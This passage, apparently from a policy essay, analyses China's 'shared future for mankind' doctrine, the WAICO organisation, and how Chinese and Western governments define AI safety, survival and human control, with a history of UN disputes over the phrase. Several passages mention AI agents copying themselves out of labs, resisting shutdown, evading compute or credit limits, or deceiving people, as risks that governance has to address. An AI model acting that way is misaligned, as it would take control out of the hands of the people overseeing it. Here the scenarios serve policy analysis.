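Reading "non-alliance" as a call to end American alliances is plausible, since Chinese leaders have objected to those alliances for decades. Chatham House (2025), a British research institute, also finds "a clear counter-US framing" in recent Chinese commentary on the community. But these objections don't show that China has a plan to end the alliances, and Tobin herself expects no sudden move.

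Tobin makes an exception for the environment. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Xi admitted that China's growth had damaged nature, and he didn't offer China as a model for others. Tobin calls the aim of a clean world "a universal hope". By her standard, Chinese warnings about losing control of AI resemble the environmental part of the doctrine, because officials present the problem as unsolved and don't claim that China has a better answer. Chinese complaints about monopolies and exclusive groups are closer to the part about alliances.

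Nadège Rolland, of the National Bureau of Asian Research in the United States, drew on a much larger body of Chinese writing in *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2020), which matches Xi's proposals with the party's own worries. She links every country's right to choose its social system to the fear that Westerners will promote democracy in China, and the call to abandon a "Cold War mentality" to the fear of containment. She thinks the proposals are mostly a list of what Beijing wants for "its own needs, security, and position".

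She expects China to seek a "partial, loose, and malleable hegemony" over much of the developing world, but doesn't think it wants to rule the whole world. Under that hegemony, a country's standing would depend on how much deference it showed Beijing.

Chinese leaders haven't described the order they want, so Rolland infers it partly from scholars, many of whom, she says, prudently repeat the official line. She acknowledged in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that outsiders could outline the new order only broadly and "with some degree of informed speculation". Her reliance on these scholars is a weakness, because we would also expect them to repeat the official line to protect their careers if the phrase were an empty label. Her findings also show what the party wants to be rid of much more clearly than how anyone would run the world afterwards. Similarly,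 in *A New World Order?*, the foreign-policy analyst Mark Leonard (2026) contrasts Western leaders' nightmare of a Chinese-led order with Chinese thinkers' tendency not to dwell on the details.

In an earlier article for the Jamestown Foundation, Rolland quotes two Chinese authors, Xu and Guo, who think the community needs an adversary to hold it together. They say nothing else will make humanity unite, short of a "major threat originating from outside the Earth". Rolland is certain that the adversary they mean is the United States. Ronald Reagan similarly told the UN in 1987 that an alien threat would make countries forget their differences. A superintelligent machine wouldn't come from outside the Earth, but it could be the same kind of common enemy. If Xu and Guo are right about what unites people, a community that feared such a machine would have less need for America as an adversary.

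### Discourse power

Party leaders say openly that they want foreigners to adopt Chinese concepts. Their word for this ambition is *huayuquan*, usually translated as "discourse power". The last syllable, *quan*, can mean "right" or "power", so the term can mean a right to speak and be heard, or an ability to make others think in one's own terms. Zhang Zhizhou of Beijing Foreign Studies University, whom Rolland quotes, rejects the first meaning and says that *huayuquan* is power exercised through language.

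Rolland found no use of the term in Chinese publications before the early 1990s. From 2008 to 2018 it appeared in the titles of more than 800 academic papers. Scholars published 51 papers on the subject in 2013, 86 in 2014 and more than 100 each year after that. In August 2013, a few months after Document No. 9, Xi told propaganda officials to "grasp the right to speak".

The Chinese state's interest in discourse power began as self-defence. Zhang Guozuo, who directed the state's planning office for philosophy and social science, argued in 2009 that the Soviet government had lost its discourse power before it lost the country. He wrote that by the end "no one spoke for it and no one defended it".

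By 2019 Sun Jisheng, vice president of the university that trains China's diplomats, had a more ambitious aim, to "turn China's words into global words". She recommended gaining influence in existing organizations and creating new ones that China could "influence from the beginning". She also favoured holding conferences in China, where the host has more control over what the guests endorse. Her example was a 2017 human rights forum in Beijing, attended by more than 300 representatives. Its final declaration stressed that each country could promote human rights according to its own conditions. WAICO, which China proposed, launched and based in Shanghai, closely fits her advice.

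All this shows that officials want the phrase to spread, but it doesn't show what the phrase means. They could want it to spread even if it had no doctrine behind it.

### The same reading applied to AI

Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, thinks China used to spread its influence mainly by selling equipment and now also wants to rewrite the rules. In *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), he expects WAICO's members to agree on positions among themselves and then take them to the UN. He also worries that Chinese language models will spread censorship, since a model that avoids discussing the right to protest in Shanghai might avoid it in Nairobi.

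Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. That judgement is now out of date, because 37 countries, most of them developing, had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July. His other point, that governments can take Chinese technology and training without adopting Chinese views about state control, still holds.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, warns in CEIAS's collection of expert views that people may come to accept the habits of WAICO's members as best practice. He argues that this could happen through routine work, without WAICO replacing any other body, because it will train officials, set technical standards and bring governments together. WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), and Caster sees it as one of several parallel Chinese-led institutions. He calls Serbia's decision to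 join a "wake-up call" for Europe.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) makes the boldest claim of this kind, that "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the internet regulator. This fairly describes who has authority over Chinese AI. Who has that authority matters little if a system escapes everyone's control, including the regulator's, but it matters a good deal while people still control the system and disagree about who should.

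Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also wrote for CEIAS, explains how generosity can serve Chinese power. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, and Xi presents China as a provider of public goods. She thinks the aim is to make Chinese systems the world's default choice and to take customers and pricing power away from American companies. She mainly doubts whether Chinese companies can make money this way.

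The Chinese government may not keep the models open. According to Chatham House, Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download them. If China stopped the downloads to protect its lead, it would be doing what it accuses others of doing in the Global AI Governance Initiative. It could also stop them for safety reasons, and outsiders would find its motive as hard to judge as the motive behind American chip controls.

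### A label for every occasion

A good deal of evidence supports reading the phrase as an empty label, although Tobin and Rolland mention that reading only to reject it, and no one has defended it in as much detail as they defend their own.

Václav Havel, the Czech playwright who later became president, gave the classic description of an empty political slogan in a 1978 essay. He imagined a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer has no opinion about the workers of the world, and displays the sign to tell the authorities that he is obedient and would like to be left alone. Walzer's marchers, however, who carried their signs through Prague eleven years later, meant what the signs said.

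In December 2018 a Shanghai magazine about language put "community of common destiny for mankind" first on its list of ten phrases of the year. The editors may have admired the phrase, or they may have chosen it to show obedience and avoid trouble, like the greengrocer in Václav Havel's "The Power of the Powerless" who puts a Communist slogan in his shop window.

Such slogans can discourage dissent without persuading anyone. The political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese university students for a 2015 article and found that those with more political education were no happier with the system of government, but were more likely to think the government was strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

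Qian provides the best evidence that the words themselves are flexible. He found "community of destiny" only twice in the party's main newspaper before the end of the Cultural Revolution in 1976, but in 140 articles between 2007 and 2012. His examples put very different groups into the community:

| Year | Members of the "community of destiny" | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 and 1970 | Japan and South Korea | Attacks on their closer relations |
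| 1977 | Japan and China | The Japanese prime minister's friendly words to Chinese journalists |
| 1981 | Japanese companies and farmers | A report on business relationships |
| 1989 | Cotton-processing factories in Dezhou | A headline about local industry |
| 2008 | The party and the people | The Sichuan earthquake |
| 2009 | China and the United States | A report of Henry Kissinger's views |

Kissinger wrote in an American newspaper about "a design for a common destiny" but never used the word "community", which the Chinese translator added.

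These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all lack the words "for mankind" and date from before Xi made the longer phrase part of his foreign policy. An existing phrase can gain a specific meaning, as the card players' term "new deal" had by 1935, when it referred to a definite set of laws under Franklin Roosevelt. The better evidence that Xi's phrase is empty comes from how officials have used it since 2013.

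Chinese officials and state media have used the phrase very freely. During the pandemic, Chen reports, a party journal said that China was applying the principle when it sent masks and testing kits to more than 150 countries, and officials added a "health and wellness community for mankind". A state news agency then contrasted the idea's cooperative spirit with American selfishness. Beijing Review (2025), a state magazine, links the community to the six common values in a friendly account and calls them "widely shared generic concepts", a description that supports the critics' case. For AI, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS comes closest to this reading. She finds that WAICO's vagueness is typical of how China has announced its other recent initiatives, and she doubts that WAICO will necessarily lead to concrete projects.

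The message also changes with the audience. At the UN, Xi talks about humanity, but in June 2018 he asked Chinese diplomats to create a favourable environment for "the Chinese Dream of national rejuvenation" and, in the same sentence, to promote the community. *China's Vision for Global Governance* (Cheung 2020) analyses speeches by Chinese leaders from 2014 to 2019 and finds that they fairly consistently said that the world faces growing threats and that China is a responsible member of the present order and wants to improve it. The phrase is therefore more than an empty label in these speeches, but its content is much milder than what Tobin and Rolland describe, as one would expect when officials speak in such settings.

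The doctrine's emphasis on sovereignty has hardly changed. Kewalramani points out in *China's Vision for World Order* that the 2025 Global Governance Initiative treats sovereign equality as "the most important norm" between states. Xi said the same in Geneva in 2017, and the demand for non-interference goes back to the 1950s. The phrase may be a loose label, but officials keep attaching it to the same claim about sovereignty, and the order-building reading explains this better.

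### Why motive is not enough

Some Chinese replies to the sceptics only restate the claim that the sceptics doubt. Deng Qingke, of a party theory centre in Hunan, called foreign worries "unnecessary" on the grounds that China does not seek hegemony.

Other Chinese writers make the stronger reply that Western governments have done the same thing. The scholar Chen Shuguang argues that ideas Westerners call universal come from Western experience, and that Western modernity is "only a version of modernity, not the only version". According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute applies the point to AI, comparing an inclusive WAICO with an American approach that relies on export controls and exclusive blocs.

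Many outsiders would accept at least the historical part of this argument. The British historian E. H. Carr argued in 1939 that powerful countries habitually mistake their own interests for the good of mankind, and he thought English speakers were especially skilled at it. Basu, who is no admirer of Beijing, writes that the United States shaped the rules of the internet to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western companies. Yuen Foong Khong compares America's alliances with imperial China's tributary system, because allies get protection and market access in return for accepting American leadership. The U.S. State Department's *The Elements of the China Challenge* (2020) describes the existing order as one that rests on "universal principles" and "advances U.S. national interests". It treats the two as compatible, which they can be.

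The Chinese Communist Party may gain from a rule that keeps AI under human control, and the rule may still be a good one, just as smoke alarms still work when an insurance company promotes them to reduce its claims. The same reasoning applies to Western warnings. When the heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement about extinction, critics accused them of wanting regulations that would keep out smaller competitors. Even if this was true of some signatories, it didn't show whether AI was dangerous.

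Someone can also hold both motives sincerely. In 2016, Fu Ying, the former vice minister who signed the Beijing red lines, compared the American-led order to a suit that no longer fits. She evidently wants both a different world order and AI systems that don't copy themselves without permission.

Motive matters for predicting what people will do later. In what Rawls calls a modus vivendi, each side keeps an agreement only while it serves that side's interests. An insurance company might oppose a law requiring sprinklers if it expected to pay more for water damage than for fires, and the Chinese Communist Party might oppose an AI safety rule that weakened its hold on power.

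Americans often use the language of universal rights to criticize their own government, whereas the Chinese Communist Party's Document No. 9 treats that kind of criticism as a threat.

### How to tell the two readings apart

If the order-building reading is right, Chinese negotiators are likely to insist on the phrase and the clauses about sovereignty, even when that means fewer signatures. If the phrase is an empty label, they are likely to give up both for a small advantage.

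Loyalty complicates the test. A diplomat may fight for the phrase because his superiors in Beijing will look for it, and may give away a sovereignty clause that they won't miss. So the two concessions can come apart:

| Do negotiators keep the phrase? | Do they keep the sovereignty clauses? | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Order-building |
| Yes | No | A loyalty signal |
| No | Yes | Order-building, with the phrase as packaging |
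| No | No | An empty diplomatic label |

The recent evidence on AI is mixed. In November 2025 China (2025) submitted the Global AI Governance Initiative to a UN commission on science and technology, and the phrase was still in its second paragraph. Xi left the phrase out of his speech to the World AI Conference eight months later. But in the Chinese text in People's Daily (2026), he calls for a "just and reasonable" system of AI governance. He used the same adjectives in 2015 to describe the direction in which he wanted to reform the whole international system, and foreigners are unlikely to object to them or even notice them.

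The WAICO agreement is a similar case. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in its summary that the organization upholds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a slogan Rolland had listed among the party's stock phrases six years earlier. The ministry mentions neither a shared future nor sovereignty. This seems to match the last row of the table, but a summary can omit a clause in the treaty, and the same ministry announced its principle of "digital sovereignty" the following week.

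China gave up little by making these choices. No other government had to agree to the UN submission, and Xi could say what he liked at his own conference. A harder test would involve a government that refuses to sign a text containing the phrase, as some have done over similar language at the UN. Suppose the United States offered a binding limit on the most advanced AI, on condition that the text contained neither the phrase nor a promise of non-interference. If Chinese negotiators dropped the phrase within a day but argued about non-interference for a year, the order-building reading would have passed the test.

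## What each side means by safety, survival and human control

Even if negotiators dropped both the phrase "community with a shared future for mankind" and the promise of non-interference, they could still disagree about a single sentence requiring states to make AI safe and keep it under human control so that humanity survives. Both delegations could sign it honestly in their own languages while understanding the promise differently. Chinese officials already use the Chinese words for "safety" and "survival" in laws, technical standards and human rights papers, so we can see how they use them. Western speakers attach their own commitments to the English words.

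### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually separate safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both, so translators have to choose. China's national standard for chatbots has "security" in the English title its drafters gave it, but the English edition is titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The translators explain that the standard mostly covers accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. Yet the first risk it lists is incitement to overthrow the socialist system, which neither English word describes well.

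The meanings of "safety" and "security" also shift in English. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This ambiguity does little harm if everyone agrees about who or what needs protection.

China's official account of security is the "holistic national security concept", which Xi set out in April 2014. He listed eleven kinds of security, from political and military to ecological and nuclear, and officials have since added others, including AI. In the official English wording, given in Beijing Review, the people's security is the "ultimate goal", political security is the "fundamental task", and national interests are the guiding principle. Political security means above all that the Communist Party stays in power and the socialist system continues.

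A defender could say that this puts people first and treats the party as a means of serving them, just as a hospital exists for its patients even though its engineers' main task is to keep the power on. People are in danger when a state collapses, and Chinese officials often cite the Soviet Union as an example. Life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994.

The goal and the task can conflict. At the end of 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates about a new illness that looked like SARS. The people's security required the warning to spread. The police reprimanded him for spreading false statements, and withdrew the reprimand only after he had died of the disease. An engineer in Shanghai who found that a model had copied itself out of the laboratory might hesitate to tell anyone because of Li's case.

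Americans have had a milder version of the same problem. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI was protecting its reputation, but it had no doctrine that everyone's safety depended on that reputation.

### Survival and subsistence

*Shengcun* means to survive, to exist or to make a living. It appears in *shengcunxing fengxian*, the scientists' term for existential risk, and in *shengcunquan*, which official translators render as "the right to subsistence".

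In November 1991, two years after the army killed protesters in Beijing and Western governments imposed sanctions, the State Council Information Office published China's first white paper on human rights. The paper called subsistence the foremost right because people who are dead or starving can't enjoy any other. It argued that an independent state had to come first, since foreign invasion and civil war had killed vast numbers of Chinese people. It also argued that keeping the country stable protected human rights, since turmoil could put people's lives at risk again. Later white papers added development, and the official position is now that subsistence and development are the primary, basic human rights.

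Outsiders can accept the beginning of this argument without accepting any Chinese doctrine. The American philosopher Henry Shue argued in 1980 that subsistence is a basic right because people need it to enjoy their other rights. The United States has been reluctant to agree. China has ratified the UN covenant on economic and social rights but not the one on civil and political rights, and the United States has done the reverse.

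The ranking is harder to accept. Shue thought some liberties were basic for the same reason food is, since people who can't protest can't keep their food if someone tries to take it. The economist Amartya Sen supported this with his finding that no functioning democracy had ever had a major famine, because newspapers report hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. His main contrasting example was the Chinese famine that began in 1958, which killed tens of millions of people while local officials reported record harvests. So even someone who cares only about subsistence has a reason to want a free press.

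The double meaning of *shengcun* matters for AI because the two senses can support opposite policies. Slowing the most advanced AI may protect *shengcun* in the sense of the species not dying out. But if the word also covers a farmer having enough to eat, slowing AI may threaten it, because AI could give her better weather forecasts and provide medical help if her village has no doctor. An official who says that AI governance must protect people's *shengcun* could mean either.

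Chinese readers can easily tell a risk to survival from a right to subsistence, even though both phrases use the same word. But the word could be ambiguous in a treaty that uses it on its own. Drafters who mean only extinction can write *miejue*, which does not also refer to subsistence.

### What makes a chatbot unsafe

Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which took effect that August. Article 4 of the Chinese text requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold "core socialist values", twelve terms from Hu's 2012 party congress report that range from prosperity and harmony to patriotism and friendliness. The twelve include democracy and freedom, which are also among the party's common values of humanity. The article then lists what AI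 must not generate, beginning with incitement to subvert state power. The list also includes damage to the national image, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false information.

Companies can't test a chatbot for a value like harmony, so the standards committee TC260 turned the values into a procedure in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in February 2024. A fuller national standard, in effect since November 2025, replaced that text. Both list 31 risks.

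| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Fewest test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harm to the national image | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
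| Failures in specialized services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

*Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some of these risks, such as bias and leaks of personal information, are widely recognized outside China. Most of the list would be unremarkable to EU regulators, and even the first group includes terrorism alongside damage to the national image.

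To test a service under the national standard, a company first writes at least 2,000 questions that might draw out bad answers. Testers pick at least 1,000 at random and read the model's answers. The service passes if at least 90 percent of the answers contain none of the 31 risks. An automated check of at least 1,000 questions has the same pass mark.

A second test measures how often the model refuses questions. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers try at least 300 of each. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and no more than 5 percent of the second. The questions it must answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A company therefore can't pass with a model that refuses every question about politics. The model has to answer questions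 about the political system without harming the national image.

A 90 percent pass mark is reasonable for rude or biased answers, because one more of them does little harm, but not for dangers to human survival. A model that gave out a working recipe for a pathogen in one answer out of a thousand could easily pass, because the test has no separate pass rate for any of the 31 risks. The test also measures only what a model writes, whereas a system that escaped human control would do damage through its actions.

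In 2024 TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI's use in making biological or chemical weapons. It gave no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the advice from its requirements and risk list. The drafters may have dropped it because nobody could test it, and the committee was dealing with loss of control separately in its AI Safety Governance Framework. But the Framework is guidance, while companies use the standard when they register a chatbot with the authorities. The standard requires them to show that their model won't insult heroic martyrs, but not that it won't copy itself.

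The scope of the 2023 measures also suits controlling what people read better than keeping AI under human control. The measures cover services for the public in China, and Article 2 exempts companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the public. A system could escape from one of those laboratories before anyone released it.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "ideologically neutral", and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. Like the Chinese drafters, his officials wrote their political opinions into a definition of good AI. But the order applies only to government purchases, so American companies can still sell other customers models that don't meet its requirements.

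### Who has the controls in the rules of 2026

China's newer rules put more emphasis on control. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes measures that took effect on 15 July for chatbots that act as friends or partners. The list of banned content has grown since 2023 and now includes illegal religious activities and "historical nihilism", the party's term for doubting its version of history. Training data must also conform to core socialist values.

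Under the same measures, companies may not offer children a virtual partner or relative, or deliberately make users emotionally dependent. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and step in if someone seems suicidal. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This is human control at the level of one person being able to switch off one machine. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), over 20 percent of minors in a large survey said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. American parents would easily understand the reasons for these rules.

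Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators removed 5.61 million pieces of content in a campaign against AI misuse. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and harm to minors. Any government might target the last two, but what counts as false information depends more on who decides what is true.

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them. The agencies want developers to distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with permission, and decisions it may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent is doing and the final say over it, terms that an American safety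 researcher could also endorse.

The agencies also want agents to follow "mainstream societal values", and they want tools to detect, block and reverse behaviour that breaks the rules. Geopolitechs adds that agents are to help with government work, including guiding public opinion. So the guidelines give different people different kinds of human control. Users control their own agents, the authorities have ways to stop those agents, and the government gets agents that may influence what users think.

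Geopolitechs also explains why many Chinese experts worry less about runaway agents than Americans do. They think the frightening scenarios depend on an agent having unlimited money and permissions, when people can cap its computing power, limit its credit and shut it down. But these limits work only if the agent can't get around them, which the American researchers doubt.

Military definitions and policies show how little "human control" can require on either side. At a 2018 UN meeting on weapons, China defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can stop once it has started. This definition would exclude a drone that chose and killed its own targets if it had an off switch. The Pentagon's policy requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each target.

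### What Western talk of survival can bring with it

*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, is the best-known Western account of existential risk. It defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, or a terrible system that nobody can ever change. A worldwide totalitarian government that used technology to make itself permanent would meet this definition even if it killed no one.

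This involves a judgement about which ways of living are worth having. Ord tries to keep that judgement minimal by proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then take a long time, perhaps centuries, to think about what to do with its future. But somebody still has to decide which political systems count as terrible. A Chinese official who learned that "existential risk" could include permanent one-party rule might reasonably ask whether the AI warning he was signing was also a warning about his own government.

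The Chinese term for existential risk, *shengcunxing fengxian*, is narrower on this point, because to an ordinary reader it suggests a risk to survival, not a loss of potential. The English word in the scientists' joint statement of 2023 therefore has the broader meaning. The American one-sentence statement uses the word "extinction", which avoids the problem. People can sign it without caring about the trillions of future people Ord hopes for, since nearly everyone has a reason not to want to die along with their children.

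Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the extinction statement in 2023. He also argued, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, that democracies should gain and keep a lead in powerful AI. Under his proposal, they would protect their supply chains, keep advanced chips from adversaries and gain military superiority. They would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined them, until rivals found it better to stop competing.

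Like the Chinese white paper of 2023, Amodei starts from a danger to everyone and goes on to argue for giving his own side more influence. His worry is worth taking seriously, because if AI lets whoever has it first stay in power forever, it matters very much who that is. But someone can accept the warning about extinction without accepting his plan. A democratic lead doesn't reassure people who fear that machines will escape everyone's control, and they may think that trying to keep one makes companies careless.

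Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compared a draft of the companion rules with laws in New York and California. She found that American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what relationship they want with it, and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. Chinese regulators, she found, assume that users are vulnerable and want developers to build values into the machine. Xin acknowledges that the Chinese approach embeds values, but leaving people to choose for themselves also expresses a value, one that someone with Confucian beliefs may not share.

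The clearest statement of thick Western values about AI is a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. The Council of Europe, an organization of 46 countries that also runs the European Court of Human Rights, adopted it in May 2024. The parties must keep AI systems consistent with "human rights, democracy and the rule of law", the three values named in the treaty's full title, throughout the systems' lives. Article 5 requires the parties to stop people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and independent courts, but the treaty does not mention human extinction.

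China could not honestly join the Convention, because the party rejects the separation of powers and Document No. 9 treats Western constitutional democracy as a false trend. Like China's requirement of core socialist values, the Convention makes AI serve a political order. An American who objects to the Chinese requirement only because it is political would have to object to Article 5 too.

A better objection is that the institutions in Article 5 let people criticize and remove their government, including one that has misused AI, while the Chinese rules protect one party from removal. Someone who belongs to no party can more easily see the point of the first arrangement, because she doesn't know in advance who will govern her. The Convention's values are therefore easier to share, though they are still substantive political commitments.

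The Convention also resembles China's 2023 measures in that it mostly doesn't apply to research on unreleased systems. It doesn't cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

### Present harms and poorer countries

Some Western critics think that talk of extinction is harmful in itself. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the harms of AI are already here and come from what companies do, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They thought that talk of imaginary digital minds distracts people from these harms. Two months earlier *Time* magazine had reported that Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and abusive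 text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic for its users.

People in poorer countries also have less say in what counts as a risk. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. A health minister in a country where people die of malaria every day might well wonder why a disaster that hasn't happened should take priority. The Chinese habit of treating survival and subsistence together is most persuasive here.

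The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of catastrophic risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The results are good evidence against the claim as it applies to the public, but weaker evidence about diplomats, who have limited time at a summit and may spend it all on superintelligence.

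Extinction would also kill people in poorer countries, who have done the least to cause the danger. So a minister responsible for malaria patients there has reason to want strict limits on the most advanced AI, provided that the burden falls on laboratories elsewhere.

Chinese officials and Gebru agree that rich countries neglect other people's problems. Gebru and her co-authors want to restrain companies and protect people from the technology, while Chinese officials mostly want poorer countries to have more of it. Greater access might leave some people worse off, such as a Nairobi resident whose government buys a system for watching crowds.

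### Where the meanings meet

Particular cases separate the shared meanings from the rest more reliably than definitions do.

| Case | In Chinese official usage | In Western warnings about survival |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself to outside servers and resists shutdown | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| A chatbot helps someone make a pathogen | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| A chatbot helps tenants organize a protest that the police have banned | Unsafe, as a threat to social stability | Not a question of survival |
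| Rich countries withhold a useful model from poorer ones | A threat to development, and so to a primary human right | Not a question of survival, and possibly a precaution |
| A government uses an obedient AI system to stay in power forever | Under human control | A catastrophe for Ord, but not a case of extinction |

The two sides share common ground in the first two cases, where the danger is a physical event that would look the same to a technician in Shanghai and one in California. Whatever their views on socialism, both technicians could check whether they can stop the system, how long that takes, and whether any copies are still running afterwards. An agreement about being able to stop a system would therefore mean the same thing in both languages, especially if its drafters wrote those checks into the text and left out the word *anquan*.

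The last case is the most troublesome because the two sides disagree about what the danger is. For Ord, the system's obedience makes things worse, since a ruler whose machine carries out every order has nobody to fear. Chinese officials would see a machine doing what the authorities tell it, which is what they want. A sentence requiring AI to stay under human control would permit such a system. Many Western signatories would be alarmed to hear that, but the warning they signed was about extinction rather than a ruler's use of obedient AI.

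The protest case raises a more practical problem, because the tools that stop a runaway agent, such as constant monitoring and a remote off switch, can also stop an agent that is helping the tenants. Engineers can't build a switch that works only for good reasons. If an American laboratory shared its monitoring methods with a Chinese one, it might help protect both countries from an escaped agent, but it might also help protect the landlord from the tenants' protest. Negotiators could limit sharing to tests and methods for securing a laboratory's own computers, which are of little use against tenants.

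## Which parts of the language other governments have accepted or refused

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have accepted several of the same texts about AI, none of which contains the phrase "community with a shared future for mankind". Chinese diplomats have pressed harder for the phrase in UN documents on other subjects, where foreign governments accepted it at first and later resisted it.

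### The phrase at the United Nations

In March 2017 the Security Council voted unanimously to renew the UN's mission in Afghanistan, in a resolution that included the words "a community of shared future for mankind". The United States, Britain and France voted for it. They wanted the mission to continue and probably thought the phrase had no practical effect.

The United States took the phrase more seriously a year later. In March 2018 China proposed a resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" at the Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states. The resolution called for "a community of shared future for human beings" but specified no immediate action, according to a New York Times report that China Digital Times reproduces. The Council passes most resolutions without a vote, but the United States asked for one. It was the only member to vote against the resolution, while 28 voted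 in favour and 17 abstained (UN Geneva, 2018).

China Change's *With Its Latest Human Rights Council Resolution, China Continues Its Assault* (2018) calls the resolution's use of bromides "almost mind numbing" and describes the resolution as part of a plan to disembowel the UN's human rights system. Both could be true if the vague language helps the plan. The resolution's main practical request was for a study of technical assistance and capacity-building, which help governments do things they can't yet do and require their consent. A resolution about cooperation between governments does little for a prisoner who wants the Council to condemn his jailers.

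The American diplomat Jason Mack accused China of trying "to glorify its own idea of mutually beneficial cooperation", according to CGTN's *China slams American 'arrogance' after US rejects human rights resolution* (2018). The United States also said in its statement that China wanted to weaken the UN's human rights norms. The Americans objected to putting a Chinese leader's idea into UN language and to replacing those norms with it, but they didn't dispute that human beings share a future. China's foreign ministry answered that an "overwhelming majority" had supported the resolution, but 28 votes are about 60 percent of the Council, and the 17 abstainers evidently didn't want to endorse the text.

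In 2019 the dispute extended to the UN mission in Afghanistan. American diplomats no longer wanted the resolution renewing the mission to include praise for the Belt and Road, and they accused China of holding the resolution hostage. China threatened to veto a text without the praise, but then accepted one. So Chinese negotiators will fight for a political label, at least for a while, but will give it up when keeping it would end a mission they want.

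### The dispute over a "common future"

The best-documented refusal concerned wording that differed from the official phrase. In June 2020 the General Assembly's president, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande, circulated a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary under a silence procedure, which meant it would pass unless a government objected before a deadline. The draft ended with a promise "to realise our shared vision for a common future".

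Britain's acting ambassador, Jonathan Allen, broke the UN's silence procedure by objecting on behalf of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reports that they wanted "a better future" instead, with a reference to the preamble of the UN Charter. NDTV's *UN Changes Phrase In 75th Anniversary Draft After India, 5 Others Object* (2020) reports that the president changed the sentence. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, gives the successive drafts, and in the final version governments promise to strengthen global governance "for the common future of present and coming generations".

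The six therefore removed "shared vision" but kept "common future". This makes little sense as an objection to the words themselves, particularly since "Our Common Future" was the title of a famous 1987 UN report on the environment. *The UN's 75th birthday* adds that the disputed wording came from the earlier resolution that set up the drafting of the declaration. The wording had become suspect because it reminded people of the Chinese Communist Party.

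India's objection matters because India is not an American ally. Indian officials told The Wire, an Indian news site, that they had opposed the line whenever Chinese diplomats tried to insert it elsewhere. This objection looked like retaliation because twenty Indian soldiers had died in a border clash with Chinese troops nine days before the deadline.

Three years later India hosted the G20, a forum of large economies, and took its theme from a Sanskrit saying that the world is one family. China objected to using Sanskrit in the documents because it isn't an official UN language. But China and the United States both accepted the leaders' declaration, which begins, "We are One Earth, One Family, and we share One Future." This wording is nearly the same as the "shared vision for a common future" that India had refused from China.

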